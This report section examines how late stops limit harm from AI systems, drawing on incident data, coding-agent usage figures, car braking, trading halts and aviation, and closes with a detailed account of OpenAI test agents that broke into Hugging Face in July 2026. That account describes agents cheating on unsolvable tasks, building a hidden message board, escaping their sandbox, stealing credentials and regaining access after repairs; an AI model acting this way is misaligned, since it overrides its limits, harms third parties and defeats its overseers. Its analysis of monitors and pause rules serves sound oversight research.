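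On two collections of simulated faults, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many as earlier systems. The researchers credit much of this to its ability to undo a repair and try another. The comparison can't isolate that effect, since STRATUS also divides the work differently and has its own tools. It also doesn't show how STRATUS would perform in a live service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, notes that every report of similar agents in production comes from the operator that built them.

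The safety guarantee also doesn't protect customers while a repair is under way. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents see only the 15 at the beginning and end, but customers have to use the service while the severity is at 30. An emergency halt in the middle of the repair could be worse, because if it also shut down the undo agent, the service would stay at 24 or 30 until somebody repaired it by hand. The undo mechanism therefore needs to keep working after the other agents have stopped.

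### Where rollback fails

An agent's actions are harder to undo when they span several systems. A single task might change a file, a database and a setting, and then call an outside web service. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that each of these has its own way of keeping old versions, or none. It proposes labelling every action in a task with the same number, so that a program can later find all the changes, restore old versions where they exist, and take a compensating action where they don't, such as cancelling an order. The proposal leaves open when an agent should repair its own mistakes without a full rollback.

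Rolling back too far can cause new problems. Suppose an agent books a venue, gives the date to a supplier and then makes a mistake in the catering order. Restoring everything to the moment before the venue booking would undo the catering mistake but leave the supplier expecting an event that no longer has a venue. *DART* (2026) tests a method that finds the failed step and allows a rollback only if later commitments remain valid. The method recovered correctly in cases where a simpler one failed, and it repeated less work than restarting the whole task. A safety audit of five kinds of task found no unsafe rollbacks. Besides saved checkpoints, the system needed a rule for deciding which of them it could safely use.

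Restoring the agent itself carries other risks. If a checkpoint dates from just before a payment, the restored agent may pay again. If it dates from before the operator cancelled a permission, the agent may get the permission back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, describes attacks that exploit both mistakes. One defence is to keep a separate record of irreversible actions and consult it before restarting. An operator who halts an agent and revokes its keys should check that a later restore won't undo the revocation.

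Rollback cannot undo some harm, such as the exposure of secrets that someone has already read. It also cannot undo physical damage, so resetting a robot's memory doesn't repair a kitchen it burned. Restoring a service doesn't give customers back the hours when it was down. If a company refused someone a loan because of a corrupted record, correcting the record leaves the refusal in place until someone reviews it. In all of these cases, the agent's change is only part of the harm, and the rest happened somewhere the agent's operator doesn't control.

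Researchers have also done little to test recovery. The survey found rollback mechanisms in 27 of the 435 works it covered, but almost no measurements of how effective they were. It found no agreed definition of a recovered agent, so one team might count an agent as recovered when its files are restored, and another only when the agent can finish its task without repeating anything.

### Measuring the harm after a late stop

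The monitor experiments show little about late stops because they score a run by whether a violation occurred. In the SafetyDrift model, an agent that has leaked one customer's record is in the same state as one that has leaked ten thousand. Stopping the agent after the first record therefore doesn't improve the score, although it could prevent nearly all of the harm. ProbGuard's driving tests measure the warning time before a collision, so they don't show how much braking too late to avoid the crash would reduce the car's speed at impact.

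The earlier experiment in which agents were told to halt mid-task comes closer, since it counted how many more commands they ran before stopping. But the task was a harmless health check, so the extra commands did no measurable damage.

The laboratory tests of the Nimda worm in 2003, which measured the number of infected machines over time under different levels of protection, are a better model. A similar experiment could give an agent a simulated database and a task that leads it to leak records, then halt identical runs after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. The researchers would let any queued work finish before counting the leaked records. Repeating the experiment with a throttle, a revoked key and a rollback would show how much harm each prevents at each delay. Operators could then use measurements of how harm grows with delay instead of assumptions, though the results would depend on how realistic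 the simulated task was.

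## Records from deployed systems

Records from deployed systems show what people did and what happened next, but seldom what would have happened if they had acted differently, because nobody halts systems in ordinary use at different moments to compare the damage. For AI, the best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains from press and other reports. Perez used the database to count how often anyone stops a harmful AI system.

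### How often anyone stopped the system

Perez started with the 1,480 incidents that were in the database in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his method and dropped another 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system.

Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cut-off inside the system caused the other 32.

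In this study, a "stop" is anything that interrupted a deployment, whether or not it came in time to prevent the harm. One example is Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its release and after it had produced racist output. Perez did not count withdrawals made after a harm was complete. He recorded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days after one of them ran into a small child, but he did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a fatal crash. The line is hard to draw because a system that has finished harming one person may go on to harm another, and the 80% depends partly on where it is drawn. The coding also omits how long each stop took and how much harm it prevented.

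Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, then chose from fixed lists what had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. They agreed on the first question in 80% of the retained incidents and on the second in 60%. Much of the agreement on the first question could be due to chance, because "no stop" was such a common answer. Two coders who gave it at random, but as often as the models did, would agree in about 63% of cases.

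Perez settled some of the disagreements himself and others by rules he had set in advance. He counted cases that were still doubtful as stops. Counting them as no-stops would have raised the no-stop share to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the two models, from different companies, had agreed, and changed the coding in five where both had evidently made the same mistake.

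### Why agents were stopped more often

Stops occurred in 18% of incidents with non-agentic tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision, and 32% with agents. One would expect the opposite pattern if agents were simply harder to stop. The difference persisted when Perez held the type of harm constant, though he warns that the models' judgements of a system's autonomy were among their least reliable.

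The 32% is 38 stops in 120 incidents, and it probably has little to do with software agents. Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm. A car crash attracts attention, and the authorities can often suspend a permit, as California did with the driverless-car company Pony.ai in 2021, whereas an agent that corrupts a company's records needs no such permit. Perez leaves open whether the rate is higher because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines pose more risk.

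Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end before the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### What was missing

The coding also covered what a stop would have required in the incidents without one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or authority. Perez attributed 506 of the 632 to a missing legal or institutional power. For example, American courts kept using the COMPAS program to predict reoffending for years after critics had documented its errors, and no institution existed to review or suspend it. He attributed the other 126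 to missing technology, such as a way for Tesla's Autopilot to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky.

The count of 506 legal gaps depends heavily on one rule, which required the models to class deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a way to force its removal. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those, 175 legal gaps would remain against 126 technical ones, a much smaller majority.

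The pattern is reversed among agents, where the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in only 5. Operators of AI agents therefore can't assume from the overall figures that the switch already exists and only the legal right to use it is missing.

None of the 1,213 incidents counted as impossible to stop even in principle. This standard is weak, because an incident counts as stoppable in principle if someone could have built or authorised a stop, even one that would have taken effect too late to prevent the harm.

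The database is also a poor guide to how often stops succeed. Blocked fraudulent payments rarely make the news, for example, so an unknown number of successful stops are missing. If 2,000 were missing, including them would lower the share of cases with no stop from 80% to 30%. Perez makes the same point more cautiously, saying that a low rate of stopping partly results from collecting cases that went wrong.

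### How often users interrupt a coding agent

A company's own usage data include interruptions that ended well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. It counts interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

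People who know the tool well give up some prevention and rely more on late intervention. This is sensible for most coding work, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. But the longest turn in a thousand had grown to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. In a turn that long, an interruption may come long after the first mistake.

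Few of these interruptions seem to have been about danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude classified the reasons, and the published ones cover only about two-thirds of the interruptions, so some may have prevented serious harm. But the 9% mainly measures how often people steer an agent rather than how often they catch it doing damage.

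### How closely users read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its plans. Users seem to read the plans but approve permission prompts with little attention, although the high approval rate could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, which checks each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

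The human check added very little to the automatic one. People refused 6 commands that the classifier let through. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and both missed the remaining 110.

Anthropic published these results while announcing that the classifier, called auto mode, would become the default, so the company had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where a bad command could not damage a project they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own files.

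The company's data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the harm, which is another reason for caution. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat human approval as a reliable barrier. If a person approves a harmful action, the next chance to intervene comes after it has begun.

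### Automatic emergency braking

Cars provide much better evidence on late action, because millions of similar vehicles use the same roads, some with automatic emergency braking and some without. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't.

A 2017 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes among cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with both features ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars with neither, and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. With a warning alone, the reductions were 27% and 20%. In an AI system, the warning roughly corresponds to an alert to an operator, and automatic braking to an automatic stop.

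The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers share data with the US government, found much the same in a far larger set of vehicles. In its 2022 study, the combined system reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% and front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 53%. A later update found that the system reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in cars from model years 2021 to 2023.

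Most of this benefit comes from preventing crashes, but the injury figures suggest that late braking may also reduce harm in the crashes that still happen. In the IIHS data, crashes fell to 50% of their former number and injury crashes to 44%, so the remaining crashes were about 12% less likely to injure anyone. The same calculation for PARTS gives 8%. The braking formula predicts slower impacts, which would produce this pattern. However, the systems might also be better at preventing the kinds of crash that cause injuries, and errors in the estimates could account for part of these small differences.

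Cars with the combined system were also struck from behind 20% more often in the IIHS analysis, presumably because some drivers behind them couldn't stop as abruptly. This increase should shrink as more cars get automatic brakes. Halting an agent while other programs are waiting for its results creates the same problem.

Neither study assigned the technology at random. In earlier model years it was often optional, and people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully. The effect also depends on lighting. IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night, where the sensors had trouble detecting pedestrians.

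### What the US braking rule requires

In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued a standard, FMVSS 127, that requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that applies the brakes when a collision is "imminent". NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejects carmakers' requests to define that word, on the ground that it has its plain meaning.

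A collision that the car can no longer avoid is still imminent in the plain sense of the word, so the duty to brake should still apply. NHTSA also expects a system that has detected an imminent collision to remain active as long as the risk persists. But the tests check only whether the car avoids the obstacle. At up to 100 km/h, the car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead, and a car that slows to walking pace before touching it fails just like one that never brakes. The system must work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead, but no test measures how much braking reduces the impact at those higher speeds.

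Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. In rejecting the request, NHTSA estimated that allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and one more death a year. It valued this harm at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefit it expected from pedestrian braking.

The same estimate implies that a system that always slowed the car to a low-speed impact, but never prevented it, would keep about 95% of the benefit. NHTSA had good reason to require full avoidance, since it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed and found the stricter test achievable. But the 95% figure is more useful to someone who can no longer stop in time.

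Carmakers also argued that a stricter standard would make systems brake for obstacles that aren't there. NHTSA called this speculative but admitted it lacked the data to quantify false braking, and it assumed the rate would stay the same. The standard includes two tests for false activation, and NHTSA otherwise relies on recalls. The trucking magazine Land Line reported that 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle led to a federal investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, some of which had stopped completely in a traffic lane.

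The rule is not yet binding on carmakers. Their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the standard (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. The estimate of at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries prevented a year is therefore still a projection.

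### Trading halts

Stock markets have used pauses of very different lengths to interrupt falls in prices. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. In a later report, the two US market regulators traced much of the fall to a large sale of stock-index futures (contracts on the future level of a share index). The program making the sale adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. It sold faster when fast automated traders raised the volume by passing the contracts back and forth among themselves.

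At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The pause came after most of the fall in the futures and was too short for anyone to find out what was wrong, but it let buy orders accumulate while nobody could sell.

The pause came late but worked in the futures market, the only market it covered. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and some traded at a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made that afternoon at prices at least 60% away from their level minutes earlier.

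China's stock exchanges introduced a much more drastic mechanism on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would stop it for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. On the 7th, it hit the second limit only a minute or two after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

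A predictable trading halt gives investors a reason to sell before it happens. Suppose the index is already down 5%, and an investor had been content to wait until the afternoon to sell. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that trading will close for the day, and expects to lose another 5% overnight if it does, waiting costs her 2% on average, so it is worth selling immediately at a price up to 2% lower. If enough investors make the same calculation, their sales can push the index down the remaining two points and trigger the closure.

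Economists call this the magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator mentioned it when it withdrew the mechanism. The narrow gap between the two limits made the effect worse. In the United States, the first two market-wide limits are 7% and 13%. The market hit the first on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and never reached the second.

These events can't show how much difference the halts made. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. In the flash crash, prices had moved far from what most investors thought the shares were worth, so a recovery was likely once buyers returned and might have come without the pause. The best evidence that the halts had an effect in China is the speed of the second fall on 7 January, since it is hard to think of any news in those two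 minutes that would explain it.

### Rejected take-offs and unstable approaches

Before each take-off, an aircraft's crew works out a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still come to rest on the runway, and the aircraft can also lose an engine at that speed and still take off safely. Above V1, stopping is more dangerous than continuing, so the crew should normally take off, even with an engine on fire, and deal with the problem in the air.

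Braking slightly too late can cause a serious accident, because the aircraft is still accelerating. Suppose that V1 is 75 m/s, that the aircraft gains speed at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and that the runway is just long enough for it to stop from V1, which takes 703 metres. A pilot who starts to brake 2.5 seconds late, at 80 m/s, has already used 194 of those metres, and the aircraft leaves the end of the runway at 48 m/s, or over 170 km/h.

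A training guide by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and others examined 74 accidents and incidents from 1959 to 1990 in which an aircraft overran the runway after a rejected take-off. In 58% of them, the pilot began to stop above V1. According to the guide, many of these aircraft could have flown, though continuing is the wrong choice in the rare case that an aircraft can't fly. The data cover only overruns, so they don't show how often a late rejection leads to one. A crew that rejects the take-off above V1 on a long runway may still stop before the end, and would not be counted.

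During landing, by contrast, a safe alternative remains available, but crews seldom use it. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or above its glide path at a set height above the runway. Airline rules then usually require a go-around, in which the crew climbs away and tries again. The independent Flight Safety Foundation studied the problem for several years and found that crews went around in about 3% of unstable approaches and landed in the rest.

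Most of those landings were uneventful, which helps to explain why crews keep making them. A pilot who has often landed safely from an unstable approach may come to see the rule as overcautious. The rule may also be too strict in some cases. The foundation found that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, but still considered them the best available way to reduce landing accidents. The low rate of go-arounds is therefore mainly evidence that a clear rule will not make people stop if they expect to get away with continuing.

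The 97% figure for unstable approaches is better compared with the 86% of clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers accepted than with the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. Every unstable approach has already crossed a limit that calls for action, whereas most permission prompts concern harmless commands.

### What carries over to AI agents

Only the automatic braking record comes close to measuring the value of late action. Researchers know roughly how many cars had the system and how many didn't, and they count crashes and injuries in both groups. The incident database and the overrun study begin with events that went badly, so they can't give a success rate. The go-around and interruption figures have a proper denominator, but they measure what people did, not how much harm it prevented. The trading-halt records cover a few well-documented days and have no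 comparison group.

A company with a large fleet of agents could fairly cheaply produce evidence like that for automatic braking in cars. It could give half of its agents, chosen at random, a faster automatic pause and compare the two groups' total loss per thousand tasks, including work lost to false stops. Random assignment would remove the doubt that remains in the IIHS and PARTS figures about whether careful drivers explain part of the difference. But serious incidents are rare, so the comparison might need a very large fleet or several companies sharing data, as the carmakers do.

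The braking results apply only partly to AI agents. A car slows as soon as the brakes work, and a slower car nearly always does less harm, but an AI agent has no quantity like speed that a partial stop is sure to reduce. Automatic braking succeeds because it needs no decision from the driver when there is no time for one, and the same reasoning applies to AI agents.

The magnet effect requires someone who can see the halt coming and gains by acting first. If an AI provider announced that it would shut down its service once usage reached a certain level, customers would hurry to submit their jobs. An agent could rush in the same way if it could read its remaining budget and put a high value on finishing. Nothing in the market records shows that agents do this. A designer can lower the risk with little effort by keeping the trigger out of the agent's view, or by tightening a limit gradually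 so that there is no single threshold to beat.

V1 is a useful model for planning. Before an agent begins to move a database, its operators can work out the step after which finishing is safer than stopping halfway, and agree that only certain alarms justify a halt beyond it. But pilots can continue a takeoff above V1 because engineers have shown that the aircraft will climb with a failed engine. Nobody has shown anything similar for an agent that is behaving in ways its operators don't understand. If the alarm concerns the agent's own intentions or judgement, the operators should not treat a nearly finished task as a reason to let it continue. Someone else, or a simple script, can complete the move.

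The go-around record suggests that the people on duty should not have to decide each time whether to obey the limit. An airliner can't reasonably take control of a landing from its crew, but when an agent crosses a limit, the program that carries out the agent's actions can block the next action until a named person gives a reason to continue.

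## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and kept their access for more than two days. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI began to stop the test on 19 July.

The test, ExploitGym, sets agents hacking tasks, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see what its models could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and eventually searched Hugging Face for clues. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it.

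### Who established the timeline

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives many of the times to the minute, in UTC. Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack from logs. The independent account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

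They spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of individual runs. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

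Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, with almost no run records from before 7 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI's investigation of the incident. Their work is therefore a good source for what the agents did, but OpenAI is the only source for when its staff noticed, decided and acted.

### Where the time went

| From | To | Delay | Part of the stopping time |
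|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team notices odd behaviour | 27 June: security alert | About a month | Detection or decision |
| 27 June: security alert | 5 July: first measures | 8 days | Decision |
| 11 July: break-in at Hugging Face | 19 July: alert at OpenAI | 8 days 7 hours | Detection |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert | 19 July, 17:37: OpenAI begins stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Decision |
| 19 July, 17:37: OpenAI begins stopping runs | 20 July: new launches blocked | Up to 30 hours | Execution |
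| 20 July: new launches blocked | 29 July: last known copy shut down | 9 days | Run-down |

The agents were fast, but their speed was not the main difficulty. OpenAI had more than three days between the time agents in the July tests first got online and the break-in. Agents in training had first reached the internet through this route on 26 May, 45 days before the break-in, but counting from that date is generous because those agents belonged to earlier runs.

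### The warnings of May and June

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the team that saw the behaviour recognised it as a problem, so the delay could have been in detecting the problem or in deciding to act on it.

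Stopping the training in May might also have made the later tests less dangerous. OpenAI subsequently found that severe forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If training was reinforcing the behaviour, the danger in those tests grew with every further week of training, although nobody outside the company had yet been harmed.

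On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator access to the store the evening before, and they used it until 4 July, when their heavy activity crashed the store.

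OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. Pausing a test wastes computing time and delays a result, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a pause. But the staff had no precedent for judging how large the harm could be. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

It is also uncertain whether stopping the June run would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the incident to runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. Stopping the June run would probably have prevented the crash, but it would have protected Hugging Face only if the investigation that followed had persuaded OpenAI to postpone the July runs.

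### The repairs of 5 and 6 July

The crash led to much faster action. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, and by 01:16 the next morning OpenAI had a rebuilt package store running. It had taken the old one offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route to administrator access. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect.

The repairs worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside websites failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route. By 16:01 that day they had a new message board. The repairs had kept agents off the internet for about 47 hours, but the cyber tests had been running for no more than 24 of those hours.

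OpenAI had isolated the store, revoked keys and repaired a flaw. These measures worked as intended, but they did not change the research model, the impossible tasks or the agents' shared use of one service. The restart was probably the most important decision in the sequence, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after it. OpenAI then launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the board.

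OpenAI made a similar mistake about the attack itself. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks. Someone who sees only a security flaw has good reason to restart the test once the flaw is fixed.

### Hugging Face's containment

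The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Within 26 minutes they had posted working credentials to their board. They were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines by 16:07. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents had joined the attack by that afternoon.

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to its own summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Some were preparations on other companies' systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, gives daily counts of 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut the agents' network access.

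Hugging Face's stopping time was therefore about two days and ten hours, while OpenAI went more than eight days without an alert. Detection took up much of Hugging Face's stopping time. noze reports that several of the company's security tools had picked up signals, but nobody had rated them urgent enough or put them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

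Hugging Face closed the agents' way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing who was behind the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July after it had taken these steps, the company said it still didn't know which model the agents used. Smaller measures seem to have achieved less, because the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

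If the agents had kept up their pace of 13 July, about 80 actions an hour, they would have taken another 11,700 actions before OpenAI began stopping its runs. That estimate is probably too high, because the attack was already fading. Wijk and colleagues found that many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, for reasons they couldn't establish. Still, the agents were copying private source code early on 13 July, so even a slower attack could have done serious damage. Cutting them off at midnight on 11 July would have prevented the copying of that code and about 5,000 actions, or 40% of those taken since the break-in.

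Safeguards also hindered the investigation by stopping legitimate work. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused to process the malicious commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own machines, and says it did in hours what would normally take days.

Containment at Hugging Face protected only Hugging Face. From 13 to 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests turned to OpenAI's own research network.

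### From the disclosure to the stop

Hugging Face's disclosure gave OpenAI another chance to find the source. The disclosure described a swarm of autonomous agents that appeared to use security research software. OpenAI had been running agents on hacking tasks that week, but it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. If OpenAI had checked its agents' activity that day, it might have stopped them two days earlier.

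The alert on 19 July was about unusual activity by internal accounts, and OpenAI only later connected it to ExploitGym. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a server and created an administrator account. This damage occurred during the decision stage, after the alert had arrived.

Agents could still contribute to the harm after they had stopped running. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore had to clean up as well as halt the runs. Early on 20 July, they disabled 311 parts of the package store that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

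OpenAI discovered its link to the attack on Hugging Face partly by trying to warn the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked for exposed credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. The two companies then compared their findings.

The stop came six days too late to reduce the harm from the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already ended. It was also late for OpenAI's own network, but still useful, because agents there were gaining access to new systems that afternoon.

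### Ten days to find every copy

Blocking ExploitGym did not stop the research model, which other teams were using for other work. OpenAI's staff reported that all workloads of that model family had been shut down by 23 July. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

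OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop on the 25th if everything had shut down by the 23rd. The later order may have been broader, in which case part of this time went to making a second decision rather than to shutting down. The missed checkpoint is a clearer case, because it kept running inside OpenAI, which had trained it, for almost ten days after responders began stopping the tests. OpenAI mentions no harm from it. A list of running copies can evidently be incomplete even when the operator owns all the machines.

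### Whether today's monitoring would have been enough

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. These monitors check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. They already existed in July and covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but OpenAI had not connected them to these tests.

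The claim is plausible because agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. A page more than a day before the break-in would also have come before they found the Hugging Face credentials they used, which they did 19 hours before the break-in. But the claim is a counterfactual from the company whose monitoring failed. When OpenAI reviewed old runs, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitors include those improvements, their success on this incident is weaker evidence of how they would do on a different one. OpenAI's two August accounts also don't give a false-alarm rate.

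Even with a perfect alert, staff would still have had to decide what to do. On 27 June they had two weeks' warning and let the run continue. The monitoring claim shows, at most, that the detection delay was avoidable.

### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI's new rules also cover the decision to stop an experiment. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a default stop, a system that would terminate a test automatically if nobody answers within a short time.

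The pause rule changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. On 27 June the staff could not have shown that the alert was false, because the agents were in fact scanning the network. Under the new rule they would have had to pause the run if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI gives violating a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, but is still working out its full severity scale. Staff who thought the June activity was tolerable might have rated the alert low, and the rule would not have required a pause.

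On 19 July the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, or 13:03 if the notification had taken its full half-hour. The first serious escalation that OpenAI lists after the alert came at 14:43, so pausing the right runs by either time would have prevented it and those that followed. But responders didn't yet know which runs were responsible, so they would have had to pause a wide range of work or miss the deadline. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task, which would make a wide pause easier to carry out but no less disruptive.

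An hour would have been enough time to pause on 8 July, three days before the break-in. If the first alert had been the break-in itself, an hour would have been too long to keep the stolen credentials off the board, because they were there within 26 minutes. But a pause after an hour would still have come more than ten hours before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. The rules also place no limit on how long a problem can last before a monitor finds it.

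Automatic termination would probably have made no difference to this incident. It is a sensible precaution in case nobody responds to an alert, but staff investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, even though all three fell on weekends. After investigating the June alert, they chose not to terminate.

The pause rule would also not have prevented the restart on 7 July. OpenAI had already interrupted its cyber tests by then, and it resumed them without understanding why the agents had attacked the package store. It now promises clearer rules about who may approve a restart, and these may matter more than speeding up alerts by another few minutes.

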